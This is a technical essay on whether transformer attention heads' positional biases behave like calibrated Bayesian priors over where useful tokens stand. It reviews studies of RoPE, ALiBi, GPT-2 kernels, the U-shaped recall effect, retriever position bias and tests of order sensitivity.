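Comparing two tokens involves two errors. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the log-odds at a correlation of 0.947 is 2.3 nats, or a factor of about 10 in the odds. In the three-token example, the prior favoured the nearest token over the farthest by 2 nats, so an error of this size could cancel that difference or double it.

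The correlation also doesn't show how much of the explained variance comes from position. Suppose the keys account for 85% of the variance in the logits, distance for 5%, and the interaction between them for 10%. The additive fit would have a correlation of 0.95. But the distance effects that vary by key would have twice the variance of those shared by all keys, so a single bias curve would describe the head's use of position poorly.

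Correlation also weights all tokens equally, whereas the softmax gives most of the attention to the few tokens with the highest logits. The errors for those tokens could be larger or smaller than average.

### How slow rotation makes logits nearly additive

Han and Ji trace the additive pattern to a few pairs of components that rotate slowly and have large keys. In these pairs, the keys of different tokens have nearly the same length and direction. Randomly initialised models don't have this pattern, so models must learn it.

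Suppose the query and key vectors in one slow pair start 150° apart, and the product of their lengths is 20 nats. At distance zero, the pair contributes 20·cos 150°, or −17.3 nats. If it is the slowest pair in a head of 128 components, it turns another 30° over about 4,500 tokens, which lowers its contribution to −20 nats, a penalty of 2.7 nats. For a token whose key is 5% longer in this pair, the contribution falls from −18.2 to −21 nats over the same distance, a penalty of 2.8 nats.

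The two keys' contributions differ by about 0.9 nats at distance zero, but their distance penalties differ by only 0.13 nats. For this query, the logit is therefore close to a positional part plus a content part. If the query's arrow were twice as long, both penalties would double, to 5.4 and 5.6 nats. The logit would still be nearly additive, but doubling the penalty squares the implied prior before it is normalised. When rotation is slow and the keys are similar, the positional effect depends little on the key but is still proportional to the length of the query's arrow.

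Han and Ji describe the large components as nearly fixed in queries as well as keys, which would limit this dependence. But their theorem's assumptions restrict only how much the keys vary, and they don't report how much f changes from query to query. The theorem is also asymptotic. The interaction becomes negligible relative to the larger of the two parts as the assumptions hold more exactly, but the theorem doesn't bound the interaction in any particular model.

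They connect additivity to the models' tolerance of scrambled positions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they altered the position indices of 10% of the tokens by up to five places. Accuracy on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, was 42.44%, compared with 42.53% for the original model. Altering half the indices lowered it to 37.19%. This tolerance is weak evidence for additivity, because a slow wave hardly changes over five tokens, so a small shift would do little harm even if position and content interacted strongly.

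Slow pairs can't explain the heads that read at a fixed distance, because a pair that needs 54,000 tokens for a full turn can barely distinguish the previous token from the one before it. Cheng and colleagues found that those heads rely on fast and medium pairs, whose waves line up at the preferred distance. They also cite earlier work on Gemma-7B in which fast pairs produced positional heads while slow pairs carried meaning. A rotary head can therefore be nearly additive in two ways. Its keys can be almost constant, so that even fast rotation affects them alike, or the pairs used to compare content can rotate so slowly that distance hardly affects the comparison.

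### Positional kernels in GPT-2

GPT-2 (2019) predates RoPE. It adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so that layer's input is a sum of position and content. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses this to recover something very close to an implied prior for heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

The model normalises the sum of each token's vector and its position vector before computing the key. Normalisation divides this sum by a length that depends on both the token and its position, so the key doesn't split exactly into a content part and a positional part. For a query at position n, Gibson approximates the key at position i as the sum of two parts. The content part is the key the token would have at position n. The positional part comes from the difference between the position vectors for i and n, divided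 by a length that doesn't depend on the token.

The positional kernel is the softmax of the query's scaled dot products with the positional parts. It shows how the head would distribute attention if all tokens were identical. Multiplying the kernel by the exponentiated content scores and rescaling the result gives the approximate attention weights, as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

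Gibson found three kinds of kernel in the first layer. Local kernels concentrate on the nearest tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread over a wide stretch of text, and uniform kernels weight all positions about equally. The kernels tend to keep their shape when the query's position changes, so they depend mainly on distance, although nothing in GPT-2's design requires this. They also depend only weakly on the current token. A first-layer query is computed only from the current token and its position, so this weak dependence is the most direct evidence of query independence in any of these studies.

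For six heads with slowly decaying kernels, the approximation typically moved 5% of the attention to the wrong positions. The absolute errors in the weights then add up to 0.10, so the attention-weighted average relative error in a token's weight is about 10%, or 0.1 nats. This is a much stricter result than a high correlation between logits, but the odds of tokens with tiny weights could still be wrong by a large factor.

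Gibson also measured the denominator of the approximate weights, which is the kernel-weighted average of the exponentiated content scores. If the exponentiated scores were proportional to likelihoods, the denominator would be proportional to M(h), the average likelihood of the query under head h's prior. With "the" as the current token, the denominator was fairly stable across texts, although computer code produced outliers in some heads. A stable M(h) removes one obstacle to treating several heads as a mixture, because the heads' shares no longer need to change with the text. The six kernels were similar enough for Gibson to replace them with their median, but the heads have different content scores, so they don't share a single likelihood.

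These heads may have no source token to find. Their combined output summarizes the surrounding text, and later parts of the model use this summary to detect general properties. One neuron, for instance, responds in opposite directions to British and American spellings, such as "colour" and "color". The kernel here works more like a window for averaging than a prior over the position of one useful token.

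The evidence covers six of the twelve heads in one layer of one old model, and Gibson chose those heads because their attention is broad and depends little on content. In later layers, each token's vector is no longer just a word vector plus a position vector, so the same split can't be made.

### Architectures with separate coordinates

Some newer designs already partly separate position from content. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model to reduce the memory used by keys and values. This method compresses each token's vector into a shorter one, from which every head reconstructs an unrotated part of its key. A second path computes a rotated part directly from the original vector. The logit is the sum of two scaled dot products, only the second of which uses rotated vectors.

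S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) examined a model of this kind in *Through the Bottleneck*. The model has 114 million parameters, and each head has 48 unrotated and 16 rotated components. They trained simple classifiers to recover information from the compressed vectors. At layer 12, the classifiers recognised whether a token named a character with 95.5% accuracy. The classifiers placed tokens in the correct one of 16 position ranges 21.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% from the model's full vectors. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time, so 21.7% is about three and a half times chance, although S and colleagues describe it as barely above chance and conclude that the compressed vectors contain only content.

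Some positional information therefore reaches the unrotated score, which is supposed to be pure evidence. The rotated score isn't a pure prior either, because the model computes both its query and key vectors from the tokens. S and colleagues didn't measure how either part affects the logits, so their experiment doesn't test additivity.

An explicit positional bias doesn't guarantee a clean separation of position from content either, because attention at a fixed distance may have another source. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, assume that the logit is a content term plus a positional term, and study what the positional term can do alone. They prove that a bias linear in position always peaks at one end of the visible text, so an ALiBi bias can't by itself make a head attend most to the previous token. Yet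 the ALiBi models they trained did learn to attend to the previous token on longer inputs, which they attribute to token content.

The openly released model Pythia-1B allows a more direct comparison because it rotates only a quarter of each head's components. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how it completes strings of nested brackets. One late head, with 64 rotated and 192 unrotated components, helps find the opening bracket that the next closing bracket must match. The researchers recalculated this head's attention from each set of components separately and counted how often the matching bracket received the most weight.

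| Components used | Matching bracket receives the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
| 64 rotated | 0.041% |

The unrotated components account for most of the head's success. The rotated components almost never pick the right bracket alone, but this doesn't mean they have no effect. The matching brackets were at distances of 2 to 24, weighted equally, so a positional term that always peaked at one of these distances would be right a few per cent of the time. The rotated score therefore probably peaks elsewhere, perhaps on the query's own token or at the start of the string. A geometric prior peaks on the query's own token, so it would score zero on this test even if it improved the posterior. The gain from 15.27% to 17.57% is a better measure of the rotated components' contribution.

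Ji and colleagues also replaced the key of the matching bracket with the key from the same position in another string, which had a different type of bracket there. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, so content matters when position is fixed. The experiment doesn't test additivity, which would require making the same swap at several distances and checking whether the logit always changed by the same amount. The swap also changed the rotated and unrotated components together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

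### Retrieval by place and by name

Position and content can also combine at the level of the whole model. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." They identified three mechanisms. The positional mechanism finds the position of the clause that mentions pie, then reads the name from the clause at that position. The lexical mechanism finds the name through the word "pie". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to "Ann".

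To tell these mechanisms apart, they ran a model on two lists and copied the internal vector of the final token from one run into the other. They designed the lists so that each mechanism would then lead to a different answer. All three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to the middle.

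Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the score of each candidate answer as the sum of three terms: positional, lexical and reflexive. The positional term is a bell-shaped bump centred on the indicated clause, while the other two each raise the score of one clause. For Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model, the predicted distributions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. Without the positional term, the similarity was 0.67. Replacing the bump with a positional term that raises the score of only one clause gave 0.85, and using that replacement term alone gave 0.44.

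The mixture is therefore roughly additive in logits, but these are next-token logits, not attention logits. The distributions are averages over 150 interventions for each combination of clauses, which hides differences between individual inputs. The mechanisms interact even in these averages. When the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby clauses, the lexical effect grows and the positional effect shrinks. The reflexive mechanism suppresses a lexical effect close to it. The strength of the lexical term in the formula can also depend on the clause's place in the list, so the formula doesn't fully separate position from content.

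The positional term is not a prior either. In Bayesian terms, it is evidence in the form of a position, because the preferred place depends on the query. The model can't determine which clause to point to until the question mentions pie, whereas a prior would favor some clauses before the model reads the question.

### Additivity and query independence

| Case | Additivity | Query independence |
|---|---|---|
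| Fixed-distance heads (Cheng and colleagues) | Nearly holds if keys are constant | Nearly holds if queries are constant |
| Llama heads (Han and Ji) | Holds roughly for each query | Not measured |
| Six GPT-2 heads (Gibson) | Holds closely | Nearly holds |
| Latent attention (S and colleagues) | Partly built in, not measured | Not measured |
| Pythia bracket head (Ji and colleagues) | Partly built in, not measured | Not measured |
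| Bound entities (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Holds roughly for output logits | Fails |

Additivity is a reasonable first approximation for many trained heads, even though RoPE doesn't impose it. The errors may be as large as the positional effects, so the approximation is safer for describing a head's general preference than for calculating the odds between two tokens. Query independence has much less support. Only the GPT-2 kernels and some of the fixed-distance heads come close to it, and both are special cases where content matters little. For a typical rotary head, the evidence supports a positional preference for each query, but not a single prior shared by all queries.

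The false-distance method could directly test whether a head's positional prior is independent of the query. Repeating it for many queries would give one positional curve per query, up to a constant that the softmax cancels. Nearly identical curves would mean that the head has a single prior, while variation between them would show how much of its positional preference comes from the query. The test needs no retraining because it uses queries and keys that the model already computes.

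If the curves differ between queries, averaging them gives the wrong prior. Suppose half of the queries favour a near token over a far one by 0.99 to 0.01, the other half favour neither, and these preferences match the actual probabilities that each token is the source. The near token is then the source with probability 0.745 overall, but averaging the log-odds gives 2.3 nats, or a probability of 0.91. Comparing such a head with the data therefore requires converting each query's curve into probabilities before averaging.

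## Do the preferences match where useful tokens stand?

A calibrated prior matches how often the source token is at each distance. Suppose the source is one place back for 40% of a head's queries and ten places back for 5%. The biases at those two distances should differ by log 8, or 2.1 nats. A larger difference would underweight sources ten places back, and a smaller one would overweight them.

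Ordinary text has no labels for source tokens, so researchers can't count them directly. Instead, they have measured how much distant text helps with prediction. They have also trained models on tasks with the answer placed at chosen positions, to see whether the models come to prefer those positions.

### How dependence falls with distance in text

The mutual information between two symbols is the number of bits that one provides about the other. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, found that in English and French text this information falls roughly as a power law with the number of symbols between the two. They also proved that no Markov process, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, can produce a power law. The typical Markov process gives exponential decay, so ALiBi's prior would suit text generated by such a process.

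Lin and Tegmark show that a recursive grammar can make the dependence between symbols decay as a power law of the distance between them. The grammar replaces one symbol with two that depend on it, then replaces each of those with two more, and so on. Two symbols 1,000 places apart typically have a common ancestor about 10 generations back, and two 1,000,000 places apart have one about 20 generations back. Each generation weakens the dependence by a constant factor, so it decays exponentially with the logarithm of the distance, which is a power law.

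The measurements on text are less secure than the theory. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputes that Lin and Tegmark's method properly shows a power law in natural language, and objects that they used no standard natural-language text. Lin and Tegmark note that markup dominates the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample, and that poems dominate it in their French sample.

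*Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) avoids the markup problem by measuring dependence between parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. A power law fits the decay better than an exponential does, with a reduced chi-squared of 0.26 against 0.98. But a value near 1 normally means that a curve fits the data to within measurement error, so the exponential is not ruled out. The study also finds that dependence falls as a power law with distance in the syntax tree. The grammar explanation requires an exponential there, so the power law in text may have another cause.

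Mutual information between two symbols has a further drawback as a guide to the prior, because it includes information that nearer text has already supplied. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, remove this overlap. They gave open language models the last A bytes before a point in a long document, scored the next 32 tokens, and repeated the test with a longer context of B bytes. The improvement measures only what the more distant text adds. If these gains follow the same pattern at every scale, apart from a constant factor that depends on the scale, they must have the form

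gain = K · (A^(−η) − B^(−η))

where η is positive, or grow with log(B/A) in the limiting case of η = 0. Long documents fit the pattern at every length that Lufkin and colleagues measured, with η above zero.

This formula gives a candidate for the calibrated prior. The gain from one more byte at distance t is proportional to t^(−1−η). If source tokens improve predictions equally on average at every distance, their distances follow the same power law. Earlier estimates that Lufkin and colleagues review imply exponents between about 1.05 and 1.5, and those made with large language models imply 1.24 to 1.43. Measuring distance in tokens instead of bytes doesn't change the exponent.

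All these exponents are above 1, so the prior has a finite sum, but its tail is heavy. With exponents from 1.24 to 1.43, 37% to 58% of the probability beyond distance 100 lies beyond distance 1,000. For ALiBi's flattest head, with a slope of 1/256, the share is 3%.

The table shows how much the average of −log P(T) increases when the wrong prior is used instead of the correct one, where P(T) is the prior on the source token. The source's distance follows a power law with exponent 1.3 over 10,000 tokens.

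| Prior | Average of −log P(T) | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1.3 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 4.54 | 0.29 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 5.01 | 0.76 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 6.49 | 2.24 |
| Uniform | 9.21 | 4.96 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/32 | 11.01 | 6.76 |

The slope of 1/256 is almost exactly the best for an exponential here, yet a power law with a clearly wrong exponent loses only a third as many nats. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the loss from the 1/256 slope rises to 5.6 nats. A logarithmic bias like KERPLE's can match the distribution closely if training finds the right exponent. An ALiBi layer does better than this comparison suggests, because its eight heads have different slopes, but none of them covers distances in the thousands well.

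These gains may overstate how often the source is far away, because a distant token might help rarely but greatly. They may also understate the value of distant text, because the language models that Lufkin and colleagues used have positional preferences of their own and might underuse it. A prior fitted to these measurements would then underweight distant text too. Using two model families and two sizes of each reduces this risk, but all four models are transformers trained on next-token prediction.

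### The rational analysis of memory

Psychologists made a similar comparison for human memory decades earlier. In the rational analysis of memory, which John Anderson developed with Robert Milson (1989) and Lael Schooler (1991), forgetting reflects the odds that a memory will be needed. These odds combine the memory's history of use with the cues present now:

odds(needed | history, cues) = odds(needed | history) × Π [P(cue | needed) / P(cue | not needed)]

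The product runs over the cues, which the formula treats as independent. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, in which the history corresponds to an attention head's positional bias and the cues to its content score. For example, suppose the odds of needing a memory are inversely proportional to the time since its last use. Before the cues are counted, the log odds for a memory last used 100 days ago are then 4.6 nats lower than for one used yesterday. Two cues that are each ten times as likely when the older memory is needed exactly offset this difference.

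Anderson and Schooler tested the history term against records of the environment. They counted how often words recurred in New York Times headlines and in speech to children, and how often the same people sent Anderson email. The odds that a word or sender would appear again fell roughly as a power of the time since the last appearance, and human forgetting follows a similar curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, cite later work that extends the match to social media posts.

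A positional prior needs this kind of check, because the counts come from the environment and not from the memory being tested. But in Anderson and Schooler's account, the odds that a memory is needed depend on how often it was used as well as how recently. A distance bias depends only on how far back a token is. If a contract refers to a definition on every page, the definition's history of use makes it likely to matter again, but ALiBi lowers its prior with every new token. The odds also apply to each memory separately, so several memories can be needed at once, while a softmax divides a fixed total among the tokens.

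### Training on tasks with known demands

Salvatore and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the U-shape, a pattern in which language models use information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle. They asked whether it could be an adaptation to what training demands. Liu and colleagues originally found the pattern in 2023, in models such as GPT-3.5, by moving the relevant document around in question-answering prompts.

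GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B were trained from random starting weights on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to output the whole list, in any order, so every position was equally useful. In the running span task, a cue asked for the last n nouns, with n chosen at random between 1 and 7. If each n is equally likely, the last noun belongs to every answer, the fourth from last to four answers in seven, and the eighth from last to none. For a noun drawn at random from the required nouns pooled across all answers, the calibrated prior is therefore 0.25 on the last position and falls in equal steps to 0.04 on the seventh from last.

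After training on the free recall task, the models recalled almost every noun and tended to start at the beginning of the list and continue in order. After training on the running span task, they recalled the nouns nearest the end best. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. Llama still made almost no errors, but it now started recalling from either end of the list.

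Only the recency half of the U matches the demand. The combined task required all positions equally and then the last few again, so a calibrated prior would be flat with a rise only at the end. Salvatore and colleagues call the U-shape an optimal adaptation under architectural constraints, and cite an analysis of human memory in which starting from the beginning is the best strategy for free recall. But they trained their models on randomly shuffled answers, for which the best prediction gives every noun the same chance of coming first, so the training targets don't reward starting at the beginning. If the models always output their top choice, even a slight preference for the first noun would make them start there every time, so the behaviour may exaggerate a small bias.

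To test the role of architecture, Salvatore and colleagues repeated free recall with two other models. A recurrent network, which also reads and writes from left to right, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to both earlier and later ones, was about equally likely to start recall anywhere in the list. The recurrent network has no stack of masked attention layers, so the causal mask can't be the whole cause, but reading in one direction may be enough. T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

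Attention sinks also contribute to the primacy effect. The researchers disrupted whole layers in which heads gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.8. This worsened free recall, most of all for the first noun, but did not significantly change running span. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models' recall was no longer U-shaped. Other heads in the disrupted layers may be partly responsible, although disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions.

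The U-shape also appeared in a task closer to next-token prediction. The model received a list of symbols, then a few consecutive symbols from it, and had to supply the ones that followed. Performance was close to its maximum when the questions came from all parts of the list or mostly from near its end. Mixing these two kinds of questions produced a clear U-shape in the GPT-2 models and a much smaller one in Llama.

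### Retrievers that follow their training data

Dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and rank the documents by similarity, provide more direct evidence that data can set positional preferences. They often favour documents whose relevant passage is near the beginning. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) tests whether training data can reverse that preference.

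Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into a beginning, a middle and an end, and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one part could answer. Three ranking models had to agree on which part held the answer. They then fine-tuned eight pretrained models on about 41,000 examples each, with the answers always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly.

All eight models came to favour the position where answers appeared in their training data. Scores are nDCG@10, which is at most 1 and is higher when the right document ranks nearer the top. For answers near the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. For answers far into a passage, it scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. The table compares all four versions of this model on the same benchmark. Sensitivity is one minus the ratio of the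 lowest score at any position to the highest, so it is zero when position makes no difference.

| Answers in training | Mean score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.546 | 0.395 |
| Middle | 0.626 | 0.283 |
| End | 0.556 | 0.409 |
| Spread evenly | 0.655 | 0.068 |

Spreading the answers evenly weakened the positional preference in every model. Across the benchmarks that vary the answer's position, it lowered sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% relative to the most sensitive of the three skewed versions. The even version's average performance was the best of the four or close to it.

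Like any prior, an uneven preference helps when it matches where the answers are and can hurt when it doesn't. In FEVER, a standard collection whose evidence is mostly near the beginning of documents, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and those trained evenly averaged 0.357. In SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the models trained on beginnings did worse, averaging 0.351 against 0.393.

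Fine-tuning also overrode the models' earlier tendencies. Before fine-tuning, removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's document vector by 0.102, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014. After training on beginnings, removing the last third changed the vector by 0.029 and removing the first third changed it by 0.257. In another test, Yu and colleagues removed BERT's position embeddings and fine-tuned it again. This took away BERT's explicit information about order, since it has no causal mask. Training on beginnings or ends then no longer produced a preference for either.

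The experiment is limited evidence about priors in language models because its queries are synthetic and a retriever learns to compress a document into one vector, not to predict the next token. Wikipedia articles also tend to open with a summary, so a passage's position partly coincides with its role. Yu and colleagues rearranged the parts of documents and found that the preference followed position rather than content, but they call the training distribution the dominant factor, not the only one.

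### Preferences that precede training

Another explanation is that transformers favour certain positions regardless of the data, because the causal mask gives early tokens more influence with every layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that, in a model made only of masked attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share of the total influence approaches one as depth increases.

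Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention layer unchanged. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates their effect in an untrained model, where queries and keys are random and each head therefore attends almost evenly to the visible tokens. If we ignore the operations that act on each token separately, each layer replaces a token's vector with 1 − α times that vector plus α times the average over all tokens up to that point. Repeating this for H layers gives the influence of every token on the last token.

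The result is a lopsided U-shape. With 24 layers and α = 0.1, for example, the residual connections alone give the last token 0.08 of the total influence over its own output. A token 1% of the way into a long text has about 7.4 times the influence it would have if influence were spread evenly, and a token in the middle has about 0.46 times. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the last token therefore has about 350 times the influence of a middle one.

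Chowdhury calls the middle a "factorial dead zone" because the influence of paths that pass through attention in every layer shrinks with the factorial of the depth. But most paths in this example use attention in only a few layers, and those that use it once spread their influence evenly over the text. They alone give a middle token 0.21 of the influence it would have if all influence were spread evenly.

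In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers, Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change to each input token affects the final output. The calculated curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured one, and removing the rotary embeddings made almost no difference. Rotating random vectors leaves them random, so the embeddings have no systematic effect before training. The largest influence was about 100 times the smallest in the untrained model and about 1,000 times the smallest in the pretrained one.

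Chowdhury concludes that training doesn't overcome the built-in valley. But the valley gets ten times deeper during training, which could equally come from the data, since attending to recent tokens helps predict text. Before training, the recency effect is a spike at the last token alone. In the pretrained model it extends over the final 10% to 15% of the text, so this model learned its gradual preference for recent tokens.

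### Measurements on newer models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extended the approach to pretrained models with up to 176 billion parameters. One of these, Qwen3-8B, is much newer than the models behind the original U-shape result. The researchers estimated how strongly each layer's attention contributes relative to the residual connection, instead of assuming one value of α for all layers. They then multiplied the layers together and compared each token's predicted influence with its measured influence.

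For the ALiBi models, the prediction sets every content score to zero, so it depends only on the heads' implied priors, averaged within each layer, and the measured strength of attention. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.02 for MPT-30B, 0.03 for Falcon-RW-7B and 0.11 to 0.15 for the other three. Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, including rotary models, the error averaged 0.09. It averaged 0.62 for a version without residual connections, which wrongly puts almost all the influence on the first token.

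The result is evidence that the implied priors describe what these models do on average, even though ALiBi's slopes were never fitted to text. It doesn't show that the priors are calibrated. It also doesn't rule out a role for learning, because the strength of attention in each layer comes from the trained model. The main tests used texts of only 256 tokens. For the rotary models, the prediction includes attention measured on real text, because removing the content would also remove the rotary position signal.

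Both 2026 studies measure influence, not correct answers. A token in the middle can have little influence on average and still determine the output when a question refers to it. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval errors for future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measures retrieval accuracy. The studies therefore show that information flow through open models is still U-shaped, but not how much accuracy current models lose when the useful information is in the middle of the context.

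### What separates data from architecture

Training a model on data in which every position is equally useful can distinguish the two accounts, because any remaining preference must come from the architecture or the training process. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports such a test with small attention-only networks. Each example had eight labeled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position.

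The test examples placed identical items at two positions with different labels, so content gave no reason to prefer either. A calibrated head would show no preference between them. The trained networks favoured the earlier item, and networks with more layers favoured it more strongly. Adding an ALiBi-style bias or rotary embeddings shifted some of the preference towards recent items, and the ALiBi-style bias shifted it more.

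A second test in the same study used training data in which the answer was always first or last. Two-layer networks with rotary or sinusoidal position signals learned to favour both positions, and their accuracy formed a U-shape. A network with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. None of the study's other training distributions produced a U-shape, including the one that spread answers evenly. In these networks, the architecture determined which preferences were easy to learn, but the U-shape also required training data with answers concentrated at both ends.

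The dense retriever results suggest more strongly that positional preferences come from data. If the causal mask left a lasting preference, the four models with a causal mask should have stayed more sensitive to position than the four without one after training on about 41,000 position-balanced examples. On the shorter benchmark, sensitivity was 0.07 to 0.13 for the models with the mask and 0.08 to 0.14 for those without. The balanced training apparently offset most of the mask's effect in this task. Ordinary pretraining text isn't balanced this way, so it does less to correct the mask's preference for early tokens.

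The experiments suggest that architecture provides a starting preference and that training can reverse it when the data clearly favor a different one. The recency preference in trained models is plausibly close to calibrated, since text depends most on what came just before. Primacy is harder to defend as a calibrated prior because it also appears in untrained models and in models trained on data where all positions are equally useful, and because part of it reflects attention sinks, which serve as a way of attending to nothing.

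### Why a model's preference is not a head's prior

In the earlier example of two layers with a slope of 1/2, the combined weights peaked one token before the query. The theory in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* shows that the peak moves much further back in deep models. If every layer has the same ALiBi slope m and the content scores stay within fixed limits, the influence of a token at distance x after t + 1 layers is roughly proportional to

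C(t + x, x) · exp(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) is the number of ways to divide x steps backwards among the t + 1 layers. The exponential falls with distance, but the number of ways rises, so the product peaks near x = t / (exp(m) − 1). With 24 layers and a slope of 1/2, the peak is about 35 tokens back. With a slope of 1/256, the peak is almost 5,900 tokens back, if the text is that long. Residual connections bring the peak closer, because information then skips many of the layers.

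It is also impossible to infer the individual heads' priors from the model's overall preference. Suppose one layer has a steep prior and the other a flat one. In a long text, the distances from the two layers add up in either order, so the overall preference is the same whichever layer has the steep prior. Heads within a layer are ambiguous too, since two heads that favour opposite ends of the text can have the same average as two identical heads with U-shaped priors.

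Accuracy curves are limited evidence about calibration, because a U-shaped curve doesn't mean that any head has a U-shaped prior. In the untrained model that Chowdhury analyses, all the heads have nearly uniform priors, and the U-shape comes entirely from combining them.

### Reordering exchangeable evidence

Reordering observations can test whether the whole model behaves as if it had one coherent prior. Observations are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as with repeated flips of the same coin. A Bayesian reasoner who knows that observations are exchangeable must give the same answer in any order. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* cites several studies in which language models failed a comparable test, where shuffling a prompt's examples could make performance significantly worse even though all the examples were drawn independently from the same source.

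One would expect such failures if models carry over a preference that suits ordinary text. Suppose a model sees 20 coin flips and multiplies the weight of each by 0.9 for every later flip, starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. It gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the next flip if ten tails come before ten heads, and 0.30 if the order is reversed. A reasoner who knows that the order is irrelevant gives 0.50 in both cases.

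Order sensitivity shows that a model isn't treating the flips as exchangeable, but the model may still have a coherent prior, because discounting old flips would be correct if the coin's bias drifted over time. A stricter test is whether the discount follows one rule. If the prior is exponential, moving a flip ten places further back always multiplies its influence by the same factor, 0.35 in this example. If it is a power law, the same move matters much less for flips that are already old. If the discount changes with the wording of the prompt or with what the flips are called, no single prior over distance describes the model.

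Another test checks the martingale property, which requires a coherent forecaster's current probability to equal the average of its next probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. If a model gives heads 0.70 now, it should still give 0.70 on average after seeing one more flip drawn from its own prediction. This test can miss the problem that reordering exposes. A model that uses only the discounted share of heads, with no imaginary flips to start from, satisfies the martingale property exactly for any discount factor, yet its answers depend on the order of the flips.
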